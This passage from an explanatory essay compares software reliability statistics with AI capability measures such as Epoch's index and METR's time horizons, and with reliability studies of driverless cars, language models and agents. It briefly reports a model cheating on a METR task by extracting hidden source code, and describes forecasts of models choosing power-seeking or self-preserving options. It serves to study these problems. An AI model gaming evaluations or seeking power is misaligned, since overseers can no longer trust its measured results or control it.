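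They also point out that in nearly 30 years, no airliner in passenger service was destroyed because software developed to DO-178B or DO-178C failed to implement its requirements correctly. They attribute several accidents, including the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, to unsafe requirements instead. Littlewood and Strigini reply that this appeal to experience is itself an imprecise statistical argument.

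A rough calculation supports them. About 27,000 commercial jets were in service in 2021. Even if that many had each flown 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, the total would be about 2.4 billion hours. With no losses in that time, the loss rate would be below about 1.2 × 10^-9 an hour at 95 per cent confidence. The real total of flying hours was lower because the fleet used to be smaller, and it combines many different programs. To apply the result to a new aircraft, an engineer has to estimate how reliably the same development methods will produce equally good software.

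### Measuring failures after release

Vallée (2025) writes in *Quantification of software reliability* that industry has not adopted reliability models as widely as it should have, although AT&T, IBM, Raytheon and NASA all used them. The National Research Council instead recommended following commercial companies that use dashboards to show programmers and managers trends in data such as the number of defects found after delivery.

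For software with many users, field data can replace the forecast of how often it will fail. Suppose 10,000 people each use a new version for two hours a day, and it fails 0.01 times an hour. If the program reports every failure, the developer should receive about 200 reports on the first day, enough to estimate the failure intensity to within about 15 per cent. Ten test machines running all day would produce two or three failures. The users' work also supplies the operational profile, so developers don't have to guess it, although the first people to install a version may not be typical, as Microsoft found with Windows Vista.

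Field data measure the version already in use, so after an update the developer has to start measuring again or assume that the change did no harm. This is acceptable when a failure is only a nuisance and the developer can send out a repair quickly. It is much less suitable for a reactor protection system, where a demand may come only once a year and a single failure could be disastrous.

A long record in the field may also help engineers approve software for a new use. Ladkin describes a company whose industrial sensors have had no software failures for decades. The software predates IEC 61508, so he says the standard would nominally require the company to rewrite it before using the sensors in a new safety-critical product. The new program would have no such record. Daniels and Tudor report that RTCA has directed a committee to develop guidance for commercial aviation on using service history,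 as well as commercial and open-source software.

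## How do latent-variable models of AI capability compare?

Researchers who test AI systems face a problem like the reliability modellers'. They can see which questions a system gets right, but they have to infer the latent ability behind its answers. Two well-known measures of AI progress, Epoch AI's capability index and METR's time horizon, estimate this ability with closely related statistical models. These models use richer data than reliability growth models did, because researchers can give the same questions to many AI systems and repeat the test. But it is often less clear what kind of real use the questions represent.

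### Ability, difficulty and slope

Both measures draw on item response theory, which came from educational testing, where examiners had to compare students who had sat different exams. It explains each answer by the test-taker's ability θ and the question's difficulty b:

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is one-half. The slope a controls how quickly that chance changes as ability moves above or below difficulty.

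Suppose system A has an ability of 2, system B has an ability of 0.5, and both attempt a question with a difficulty of 1. With a slope of 1, A has a 73 per cent chance of answering correctly and B a 38 per cent chance. With a slope of 2, the chances are 88 and 27 per cent, so the question with the steeper slope separates the two systems more sharply.

Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty raises A's ability to 102 and the question's difficulty to 101, but the difference is still 1 and A's chance is still 73 per cent. Both versions fit any set of answers equally well, so the scale has no natural zero. It has no natural unit either, because doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. An analyst has to fix two points by convention, much as the Celsius scale uses the freezing and boiling points of water.

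This freedom to choose the scale is harmless because every version gives the same predictions, whereas the competing fault counts in the Jelinski-Moranda model gave different ones.

The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives every question the same slope. If that slope is 1, A's odds of a correct answer are exp(1.5), or about 4.5, times B's on every question, however hard it is. The number of correct answers also gives all the information about ability that the answers contain. The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook *AI Measurement Science* explains that properties like these give the Rasch model a special status in measurement. If slopes differ, A's advantage is larger on the steeper questions, so the comparison depends partly on which questions the examiner picked.

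### Epoch AI's capability index

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions. New AI systems soon answer nearly all of the questions correctly, so no single benchmark can track progress for long. Epoch AI, a research group, therefore combines 41 benchmarks in its capability index. Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that systems tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks to one another.

Suppose system A scores 73 per cent on benchmark X and 50 per cent on benchmark Y. System B scores 38 per cent on X and never takes Y, while system C scores 73 per cent on Y and never takes X. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, A is 1 unit above X's difficulty and level with Y's, so Y is 1 unit harder than X. B is 0.5 units below X and C is 1 unit above Y, which puts C 2.5 units above B although they share no benchmark. The model predicts that C would score 88 per cent on X, which a researcher could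 check.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the item response formula to whole benchmarks, using the expected score instead of the chance of a correct answer. Anson Ho and colleagues deliberately chose a very simple model in the paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Epoch has since switched to a Bayesian version. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) says this version gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

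Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a fit that simultaneously estimates an ability for each AI system and a difficulty, slope and noise level for each benchmark. The fit does not use a system's release date or how much computing power went into it. A system needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 per cent to qualify.

Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. These two systems have no margin of error only because Epoch measures every other system relative to them. On this scale the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. A system therefore has to gain about 35 points to raise its expected score from 20 to 80 per cent on WeirdML, but only about 13 points to do so on ARC-AGI.

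Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives index scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By the formula, Astra and Fable 5.1 should score about 99 and 98 per cent on ARC-AGI, which is therefore almost useless for comparing them. On a benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 165, they should score 55 and 45 per cent. By November 2026 two newer systems, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, led the index, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

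### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, expresses ability in human working time. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which the system is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, which is usually several times longer than the AI system takes.

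*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the data behind METR's chart. The data cover 26 AI systems and 228 software tasks, most of which several professionals attempted while being timed. METR took the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For 29 per cent of the tasks, it had no valid time and used an expert's value instead. METR typically runs each AI system six times on each task, and a program scores each run as a success or a failure.

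METR then fits a curve to each system's results. If p is the chance of success, t the length of the task and h the 50 per cent horizon, the curve is

ln[p/(1 − p)] = β(log2 h − log2 t)

METR's formula is the item response formula rearranged, with log2 h as the ability, log2 t as the difficulty and β as the slope. Epoch estimates difficulty from the AI systems' own scores, whereas METR bases it on how long tasks take humans. METR's scale therefore has units that people understand, but it assumes that human time is a good guide to what AI systems find difficult.

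Suppose a system has a 50 per cent horizon of one hour, and we want its 99 per cent horizon. The left side of the formula is then ln 99, or about 4.6. If β is 0.6, we halve the hour about 7.7 times (4.6/0.6), which gives a task of 18 seconds. If β is 0.8, we halve it about 5.7 times and get 67 seconds.

| Success rate | Horizon with a slope of 0.6 | Horizon with a slope of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
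| 80% | 12 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 90% | 4.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| 99% | 18 seconds | 67 seconds |
| 99.9% | 1.2 seconds | 9.1 seconds |

The two curves are hard to tell apart near the middle. On 15-minute tasks they predict success rates of 77 and 83 per cent, and a tester would need about 160 independent tasks of that length to reduce the standard error to half the gap. But the task lengths at which they predict 99 per cent success differ by a factor of almost four.

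METR estimated GPT-5's horizons at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50 per cent success and 25 minutes for 80 per cent (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). These imply a slope of about 0.56 and, if the curve holds that far, a 99 per cent horizon of about half a minute. METR does not publish 99 per cent horizons. It says that measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. For example, if scoring mistakes made 2 per cent of the tasks impossible, no system could reach 99 per cent at any length.

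A system with a 50 per cent success rate can also succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run were like tossing a fair coin, six runs on a task would all succeed or all fail only 3 per cent of the time. With ordinary programs, too, the uncertainty is mostly about which input comes next.

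The latest systems are close to the limit of what METR's original tasks can measure. METR calls any measurement above 16 hours on these tasks unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reproduces METR's estimate of 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

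METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. It added much longer tasks, though the times humans need for them are estimates, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

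### How the structures compare

| | Reliability growth model | Capability index | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is observed | When one program fails during testing | Scores of many AI systems on 41 benchmarks | Successes and failures of many AI systems on software tasks, and human times for those tasks |
| What is hidden | Failure intensity and, in some models, the number of faults | Each system's ability, and each benchmark's difficulty and slope | Each system's chance of success at each task length |
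| What changes over time | The program, at every repair | The systems and benchmarks included, and so the fitted scores | The systems tested and, occasionally, the set of tasks |
| What the test set stands for | Customers' use, if testers follow an operational profile | A broad general ability, with no list of uses behind it | Mostly self-contained software tasks that a program can score |
| What an error in the assumptions does | Makes failures come sooner or later than forecast | Distorts the distances between systems and the scores predicted for untried benchmarks | Shifts the horizons, especially at high success rates and beyond the longest tasks |

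The AI researchers' biggest advantage is that they have data on many systems attempting the same questions. If 26 systems each attempt 228 tasks, the researchers have 5,928 results from which to estimate 26 abilities and 228 difficulties. A task that nearly every system fails is probably hard, and a system that fails where most others succeed is probably weak. A reliability engineer has only one program and, outside experiments like NASA's, usually sees each fault only once.

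AI researchers can also rerun a test on an unchanged system. This helps them separate luck from an unusual match between a system and a question. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a chapter of the textbook, adds a term for such matches to the Rasch model:

ln[P/(1 − P)] = θ − b + γ

Here γ is specific to one system and one question. It would be large if, say, the system had memorised the answer. Distinguishing a large γ from good luck requires several runs.

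In METR's data these effects seem to be substantial. If a system's chance of success depended only on the length of the task, and runs were independent, the runs would all succeed or all fail in about 60 per cent of the sets of repeated runs. Nguyen and Fithian found that they did so in 83 per cent. Repeated runs of one task therefore provide much less information about how a system would do on new tasks than the same number of runs on different tasks.

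Many software reliability growth models assume that reliability improves over time. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the time-horizon model does not use release dates, so the steep rise in METR's chart comes from the data. The chart also compares different systems, often from different companies, rather than tracking one system as its faults are fixed.

AI researchers lose much of their advantage once a system gets nearly everything right. In a Rasch model with known difficulties, the standard error of an estimated ability is

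1/√[Σ P(1 − P)]

where the sum runs over all the questions. With 200 questions on which the system has an even chance, the sum is 50 and the standard error is 0.14. If the system has a 99 per cent chance on every question, the sum drops to about 2 and the standard error rises to 0.71. Reliability engineers have the same difficulty when a program improves and failures become rare. For the strongest AI systems, the yardstick is uncertain as well. When it expanded its tasks in January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long ones.

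AI systems and their developers can also respond to the test. Epoch AI warns that developers can tune systems for particular benchmarks, which would make the index overestimate those systems' capability. METR (2026) reported that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. On one task, the system had extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Reliability engineers also had to decide what counted as a failure, but they did not have to account for programs finding ways around the test.

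### What happens when the assumptions are wrong

Some assumptions behind a capability scale can never be contradicted by observations, whereas an overly optimistic growth model will eventually be contradicted by failures that come sooner than it predicts. Epoch describes its index as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. On a benchmark with a given slope, both rises multiply the odds of success by the same factor. That is a reasonable definition of equal progress, but others are possible.

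To see why, take a Rasch model with a slope of 1, and replace every ability θ and difficulty b with A = exp(θ) and B = exp(b). The formula becomes

P(correct) = A/(A + B)

and every prediction stays the same. But three systems with abilities of 1, 2 and 3 on the old scale now have abilities of 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, so steady progress looks like acceleration. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay by Gregory Lewis, makes a similar objection to the index and compares its intervals to those of IQ scores, which also depend on modelling assumptions.

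Human time avoids this problem, but measurements of it can be inaccurate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR's averages leave out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

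The doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. This makes sense, because if every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too, and the ratio between any two horizons stays the same. The trend would be wrong if the error varied with task length. ErnestScribbler could not rule this out, because METR may have used more skilled people for the harder tasks.

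### Does the curve fit?

*Conclusion*, in the Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook, reports that item response models fit AI benchmark data well, although psychologists developed them for people. They can also expose mistakes in the tests. In one study, up to 84 per cent of the questions that researchers flagged for odd response patterns had a defect, such as a wrong answer key.

Nguyen and Fithian tested METR's curve more closely. They divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted each model to four groups and scored its predictions on the fifth. Like prequential likelihood, this scores a model only on results that were not used to fit it. METR's original method gives each AI system its own slope. A version with one slope for all systems did better on 11 of 12 measures, which suggests some of the apparent differences in slope were noise.

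Nguyen and Fithian then let difficulty follow a flexible curve instead of rising steadily with the logarithm of human time, and this model did better still on all 12 measures. Difficulty was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take people half an hour were only slightly harder for AI systems than tasks that take a few minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller advance than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

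The correction matters most for systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and it moved some of their estimates outside METR's 95 per cent confidence intervals. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves nearly coincide. But the flat stretch is a reason for caution about the tails, because extrapolating from a one-hour horizon to a 99 per cent horizon of a minute or less crosses it. Difficulty could also flatten or steepen for tasks longer than 30 hours, which METR did not have when Nguyen and Fithian wrote.

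They also estimated the systems' abilities without converting them into human time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), more closely than their own corrected horizons did. The order and spacing of systems on METR's chart may therefore reflect their ability on these tasks reasonably well, even where the labels in minutes and hours are inaccurate.

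### One ability or several?

Both measures give each system a single ability value, which can hide differences between domains. Epoch also calculates separate scores for mathematics and software engineering, on the same scale as the general index. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 in software engineering.

On a software benchmark with a difficulty of 165 and a slope of 0.21, the predicted results from the general scores are 55 per cent for Astra and 45 per cent for Fable 5.1. The predictions from the software scores are 60 per cent for Fable 5.1 and 45 per cent for Astra. The general index would therefore mislead a customer choosing a system to write code, although the gaps between the two systems' capability scores are small compared with the 16 points between Astra and GPT-5.

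METR expects horizons to vary much more across all economically valuable work, by several orders of magnitude. Some latent-variable models include more than one ability, but Stanford's textbook lists the number needed as an open question. An engineer could recalculate the billing program's failure rate for another office from that office's mix of operations. A user of the general index can't reweight the benchmarks in the same way because they have no comparable list of tasks.

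### Predicting new questions and new systems

Nguyen and Fithian's tests concern new tasks for AI systems that researchers have already tested. To place a new system on a scale, a tester can use questions of known difficulty and match each one to the current estimate of the system's ability. Stanford's textbook cites a study by Sang Truong and colleagues in which 50 questions chosen this way led to decisions as accurate as those from thousands. The textbook also reports that what researchers learn about the questions carries over from one benchmark to another. These savings depend on the difficulties staying valid for new generations of AI, and the textbook says researchers have barely begun to study how the difficulties drift.

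Predicting the ability of a system that does not exist yet requires a trend as well as a model of ability. One basis for such predictions is the finding in Truong's study that ability rises in proportion to the logarithm of the computing power used in training. Cotra, who now works at METR, relied mainly on the trend in horizons. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20 per cent chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. The horizon reported in November, a working week, is close to 40 hours, so her central estimate was too low, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

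Each measure can also serve as a check on the other. When Epoch launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon. GPT-6 Astra scores 16 points above GPT-5, which implies 3.2 doublings, from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 21 hours. This is about half the reported horizon of a working week, which is fairly close for a rule of thumb extrapolated over a ninefold increase.

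The measures may share errors, as the growth models did on the SS3 failure data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. An acceleration in 2024 appears in both measures, but Lewis suggests it may be an artefact of how researchers measure AI, since they choose benchmarks partly based on what current systems can do.

### From test tasks to real work

Neither AI measure has an operational profile. Epoch looks for benchmarks that are varied, economically valuable and widely used, but does not weight them by how often people ask AI systems to do such tasks. METR's tasks are more narrowly defined, with clear instructions and little need for background knowledge, so METR compares them to work for a new employee or a freelance contractor. It found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when results were scored automatically.

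METR's November update included some work that requires judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Hong tested six systems on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on the index, but Astra scored 17 percentage points lower than Fable on these tasks.

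Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from the index with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about work inside their companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The tasks, the extrapolation and differences in how the companies judged success may all contribute to the gap, and the comparison does not separate their effects. But even if the extrapolation were ten times too high, the horizons on test tasks would be three or four times as long as the companies' figures.

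## What happens when reliability methods are applied to AI systems?

Capability scores estimate how difficult a task an AI system can do, but not how often it will fail in use, which is what a passenger in a driverless car or a company with an automated help desk needs to know. Researchers have tried to measure failure more directly in driverless cars, language models and AI agents. Reliability methods work fairly well for cars, because companies record both failures and miles driven. Hardly anyone publishes comparable records for language models and agents.

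### How many miles show that a car is safe?

In 2013, crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock used the standard formula for a failure-free test in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, and calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they were at least as safe. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously between 2009 and 2015.

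No fleet is likely to be perfect, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed if some people died. Estimating a failure rate to within 20 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, takes (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 failures. At the human death rate, that means 8.8 billion miles. To show that cars with a true failure rate of λ1 are safer than people with a rate of λ0, the number of miles is

n = λ1[(1.645 + 0.842)/(λ0 − λ1)]²

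The two numbers in the formula give 95 per cent confidence and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. With these values, n is about 11 billion miles if the cars are 20 per cent safer, and 215 billion if they are only 5 per cent safer.

| What the miles must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
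| No worse than people, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Failure rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% safer than people | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The comparison is with all American driving, so the test miles would have to include a similar mix of roads and weather. The human rate is also changing. It has fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, in large part because vehicles are safer.

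The number of years depends on the size of the fleet. A taxi service with 5,000 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would cover 275 million miles in about 13 months but would need 44 years to cover 11 billion. By then it would have updated its software many times, and engineers would have to decide how many of the miles driven on earlier versions still counted.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list for system safety specialists, objects that Kalra and Paddock ignored everything about a car except its mileage. Nobody would put a car on the road without good reasons to think it safe, so the message's author and colleagues used conservative Bayesian inference to ask how much driving adds to that confidence. They found that strong claims were still hard to prove, and that the result depended heavily on how confident people were beforehand.

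### When the driver takes over

Deaths are too rare to show whether an automated car is improving from month to month, so researchers have used disengagements, which are more common. A disengagement occurs when the technology fails or the driver has to take control to stay safe. California requires companies that test automated cars with a driver on board to report every disengagement.

Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, studied reports from four companies for the two years to November 2019. They treated disengagements as failures and modelled the failure intensity of car i on day t as

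λ_i(t) = λ0(t)x_i(t)

where x_i(t) is the distance it drove that day, in thousands of miles, and λ0(t) is the company's disengagement rate per thousand miles. Mileage plays the same role here as execution time does for software. If λ0 is 0.1 and a car drives 200 miles a day, it should have one disengagement about every 50 days.

The candidates for λ0 were the Musa-Okumoto formula, two other standard growth curves, and a spline, which is a flexible curve made by joining smooth pieces. The three standard curves fitted Waymo's data almost equally well, and no curve was best for all four companies. The best-fitting curves showed falling rates at Waymo, Cruise and Pony AI, and a constant rate at Zoox.

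Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) reanalysed the same records in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Yili Hong worked on both studies). They added up each company's disengagements by month and fitted a steady percentage change in the rate per mile. The ranges in the table's last column are 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated from their results.

| Company | Miles driven | Disengagements | Rate per 1,000 miles, start to end (2021 analysis) | Change in rate per month (2026 analysis) |
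|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2.7 million | 224 | 0.1 to 0.05 | −2.1% (−5.1% to +1.0%) |
| Cruise | 1.3 million | 154 | 0.2 to 0.05 | −7.0% (−9.1% to −4.7%) |
| Pony AI | 191,000 | 43 | 10 to 0.1 | −13.6% (−20.4% to −6.2%) |
| Zoox | 98,000 | 58 | 0.6 throughout | +0.8% (−3.6% to +5.5%) |

Waymo's monthly totals varied about twice as much as they would if disengagements happened independently at the fitted rate, perhaps because routes changed or several disengagements had one cause. Once Pan and colleagues widened the margin of error to allow for this, Waymo's improvement was no longer clear. Its data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 70 per cent in the disengagement rate over two years to a rise of more than a quarter. Pony AI's improvement remains clear, but its very high starting rate came from two cars that had driven few miles.

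Neither study used its model to forecast disengagements in a later period, so the better fit of one curve is weak evidence that it would predict well. The same was true of curves fitted to ordinary software.

Under the reporting rules, companies gave only monthly totals until December 2017, so nobody could model the dates of individual disengagements. A disengagement still depends on someone's judgement that the car needed help, and a nervous test driver may take over more often than a relaxed one. Pan and colleagues point out that the count also misses dangerous behaviour when the driver doesn't intervene. The count can't be used for cars that have no driver to take over.

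The records used in 2021 did not include speed or road type, so a change in routes can look like a change in reliability. If a company moves more of its testing into a busy city centre, its overall rate can rise even while its software improves, just as a program can seem to get worse when people use it more heavily. Cruise and Zoox did much of their testing in San Francisco, so their rates are not directly comparable with those of companies that tested elsewhere.

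*Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) uses the disengagement rate as a proxy for reliability when planning future tests. This is reasonable for tracking one company's progress on similar routes, but it doesn't establish how often the cars would crash, because nobody knows how many disengagements would have become crashes.

### Forecasting rare answers from a language model

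*Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) applied measures such as the mean time between failures to status records from AI services, including OpenAI's. Such records can show when a service is down, but not how often it gives bad answers while running normally.

Before releasing a model, developers want to estimate how often it will give some kinds of bad answers, especially ones that could help someone make a weapon. A test with a thousand requests may produce none, but some could still appear when people make billions of requests after release. Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, developed a way to forecast what the larger number of requests will produce in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025).

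A language model's answers vary randomly, so the same request may get a refusal 999 times and a dangerous answer once. The researchers therefore estimated the probability of a dangerous answer to each request, rather than recording only whether one answer was dangerous. If a thousand different requests are all refused, a pass/fail record shows no difference between them, but these probabilities show which requests came closest to getting a dangerous answer.

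Let Q(n) be the probability that only one request in n reaches or exceeds. For example, Q(1,000) is the probability for a request at the top 0.1 per cent. Jones and colleagues assumed that for large n,

ln[1/Q(n)] = cn^(−k)

They estimated c and k from the ten riskiest requests in the test, then used the formula for larger values of n. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums and other rare values, gives some reasons to expect this pattern but does not guarantee it.

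Suppose the one-in-100 request has a 10^-8 chance of getting a dangerous answer, and the one-in-1,000 request has a 10^-6 chance. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. The formula implies it will shrink by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in n. The one-in-10,000 request should have a 10^-4.5 chance, or about 1 in 32,000, and the one-in-100,000 request a chance of about 1 in 2,400.

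Many small risks can add up to a large one. If people make n requests with probabilities p_1 to p_n, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is

1 − ∏(1 − p_i)

If 100,000 independent requests each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 63 per cent.

To test the forecasts, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 requests for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. In the main tests, a failure meant producing a particular harmful sentence, or a revealing keyword within it, and they could read the probability of that output directly from the model being tested. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among another 10,000 to 90,000, which is 10 to 900 times as many.

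The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when the researchers used 900 requests to forecast the result for 90,000. The average error across all settings was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten). A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the transformed probabilities of all the test requests, was off by a factor of about 250.

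Most forecasts were within a factor of ten, so the other 28 per cent must have missed by an average factor of more than 3,000 to produce an average error that large. Part of the error is unavoidable, because the highest probability in any batch of requests depends on luck. The forecasts were too low only 34 per cent of the time, and overestimating is safer than underestimating.

Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions when developers gave it different instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. They acknowledge that a model may behave differently in more open-ended situations.

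These were real forecasts, because the researchers checked them on requests they had not used to fit the formula. But the same generator produced both sets of requests, and nobody checked the forecasts against use after a release. Forecasting from a thousand requests to a billion would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million, far beyond the range the researchers tested. People trying to misuse a model will also change their requests when they find something that works.

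### Which uses should the tests represent?

Jones and colleagues assume that test requests come from the same distribution as requests after release. Reliability engineers would use an operational profile to make this true. The paper suggests taking test requests from past use or a small beta test, which amounts to building a profile from records. That would be a sensible start, but the Windows Vista beta shows that early users can be a very poor sample of later ones.

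An AI agent, a system that can take actions such as browsing the web or changing a booking, is harder to profile than a billing program. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that the standard definition of reliability does not yet transfer to agents. An agent has no fixed set of operations with known probabilities, because it can meet websites, tools and instructions that its designers did not list. Its environment also keeps changing. Failure is hard to define too, because an agent can reach the right result in an unacceptable way, for instance by skipping an identity check.

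Pan and colleagues propose starting with an "operational envelope", a description of the intended users, inputs, tools and conditions. Testers could use it to decide what to include, but it is not a full profile because it doesn't specify how often each occurs.

Engineers also need to record how much people use an agent, because fifty reported incidents in ten thousand tasks is a failure rate a thousand times higher than fifty in ten million. Pan and colleagues suggest measuring use in hours of work or the number of times an agent calls a tool. They found no public dataset that links agents' failures in the field to how much the agents were used. Engineers can use existing incident registers to understand why agents fail, but not to calculate how often.

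Retraining an AI system can also have wider effects than repairing one line of code. Pan and colleagues describe an experiment by Faddi and others that used growth models to track an image classifier's mistakes on deliberately altered pictures. As the researchers retrained the classifier, its accuracy could fall and later recover. Pan and colleagues recommend treating each change to a model, its instructions or its tools as a repair, and retesting the affected parts. If an agent changes itself, someone would have to retest those parts after every change it keeps.

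### Twelve measures of agent behaviour

Rabanser and colleagues chose to measure agents' behaviour without waiting for agreed profiles and definitions of failure. They used twelve measures in four groups, based on ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries.

| Group | What they measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task had the same outcome, used the same kinds of action, took them in the same order, and needed similar amounts of time and money |
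| Robustness | Whether the success rate held up when tools failed, data formats changed, or someone reworded the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matched its success rate, whether it was more confident when it succeeded, and how it did on a score combining the two |
| Safety | How often the agent broke a rule, and how serious the violations were |

The researchers used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. The other, τ-bench, simulates customer service for an airline. Of its 50 tasks, 24 contained errors, so the researchers used the other 26. They ran each task five times and tried five rewordings of its instructions. In separate tests, they gave tools a 20 per cent chance of failing. Another language model judged whether agents had broken the rules.

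The paper's first version covered 14 models released over 18 months, and the current one covers 15 over 24 months. Both found that accuracy had risen much faster than the overall reliability score, which is an average of the first three groups. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The researchers left safety out of the average because a good average could hide a rare disaster.

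The measures moved in different directions. Newer models broke fewer rules and estimated their overall chance of success more accurately, but on GAIA they were no better at telling which tasks they had got wrong. Most agents coped well with broken tools, yet many did worse when someone reworded the request. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they had more ways to attempt a task.

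These results describe how the agents behaved on two benchmarks. They are not forecasts of failures in use, and the researchers did not check them against later performance. The researchers ran each benchmark with only one set of supporting software, and other software could change the results. The models they tested came out by mid-2026, before the systems that led Epoch's index that November.

### Is consistency the same as reliability?

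The researchers measured the consistency of outcomes by running each task several times, finding the share p of successful runs, and averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks. They corrected the formula after readers found an error in an early version. Suppose one agent always succeeds on the same six tasks out of ten and always fails on the other four, while another has a 60 per cent chance of success on every task. Both are 60 per cent accurate, but with enough runs the first scores 1 and the second scores 0.04.

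Two agents can have the same average success rate even if one fails on the same tasks every time and the other fails unpredictably. The difference matters to a company that can learn which tasks to keep away from the consistent agent, but a customer who brings a randomly chosen task has the same chance of success with either. If failure means an unsuccessful task, the two agents are equally reliable under the standard definition of reliability. If the tasks represented real use, ordinary accuracy would estimate that reliability directly.

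An agent can also become more useful while its consistency score falls. It scores 1 on a task it never solves, but drops to 0 if a newer version solves that task half the time. Some of the gap between accuracy and measured reliability could therefore come from new models sometimes solving tasks that older ones never solved. The measure also overstates consistency when there are few runs. An agent with an even chance of success on every run would score 0.2 on average after five runs, although its true score is 0.

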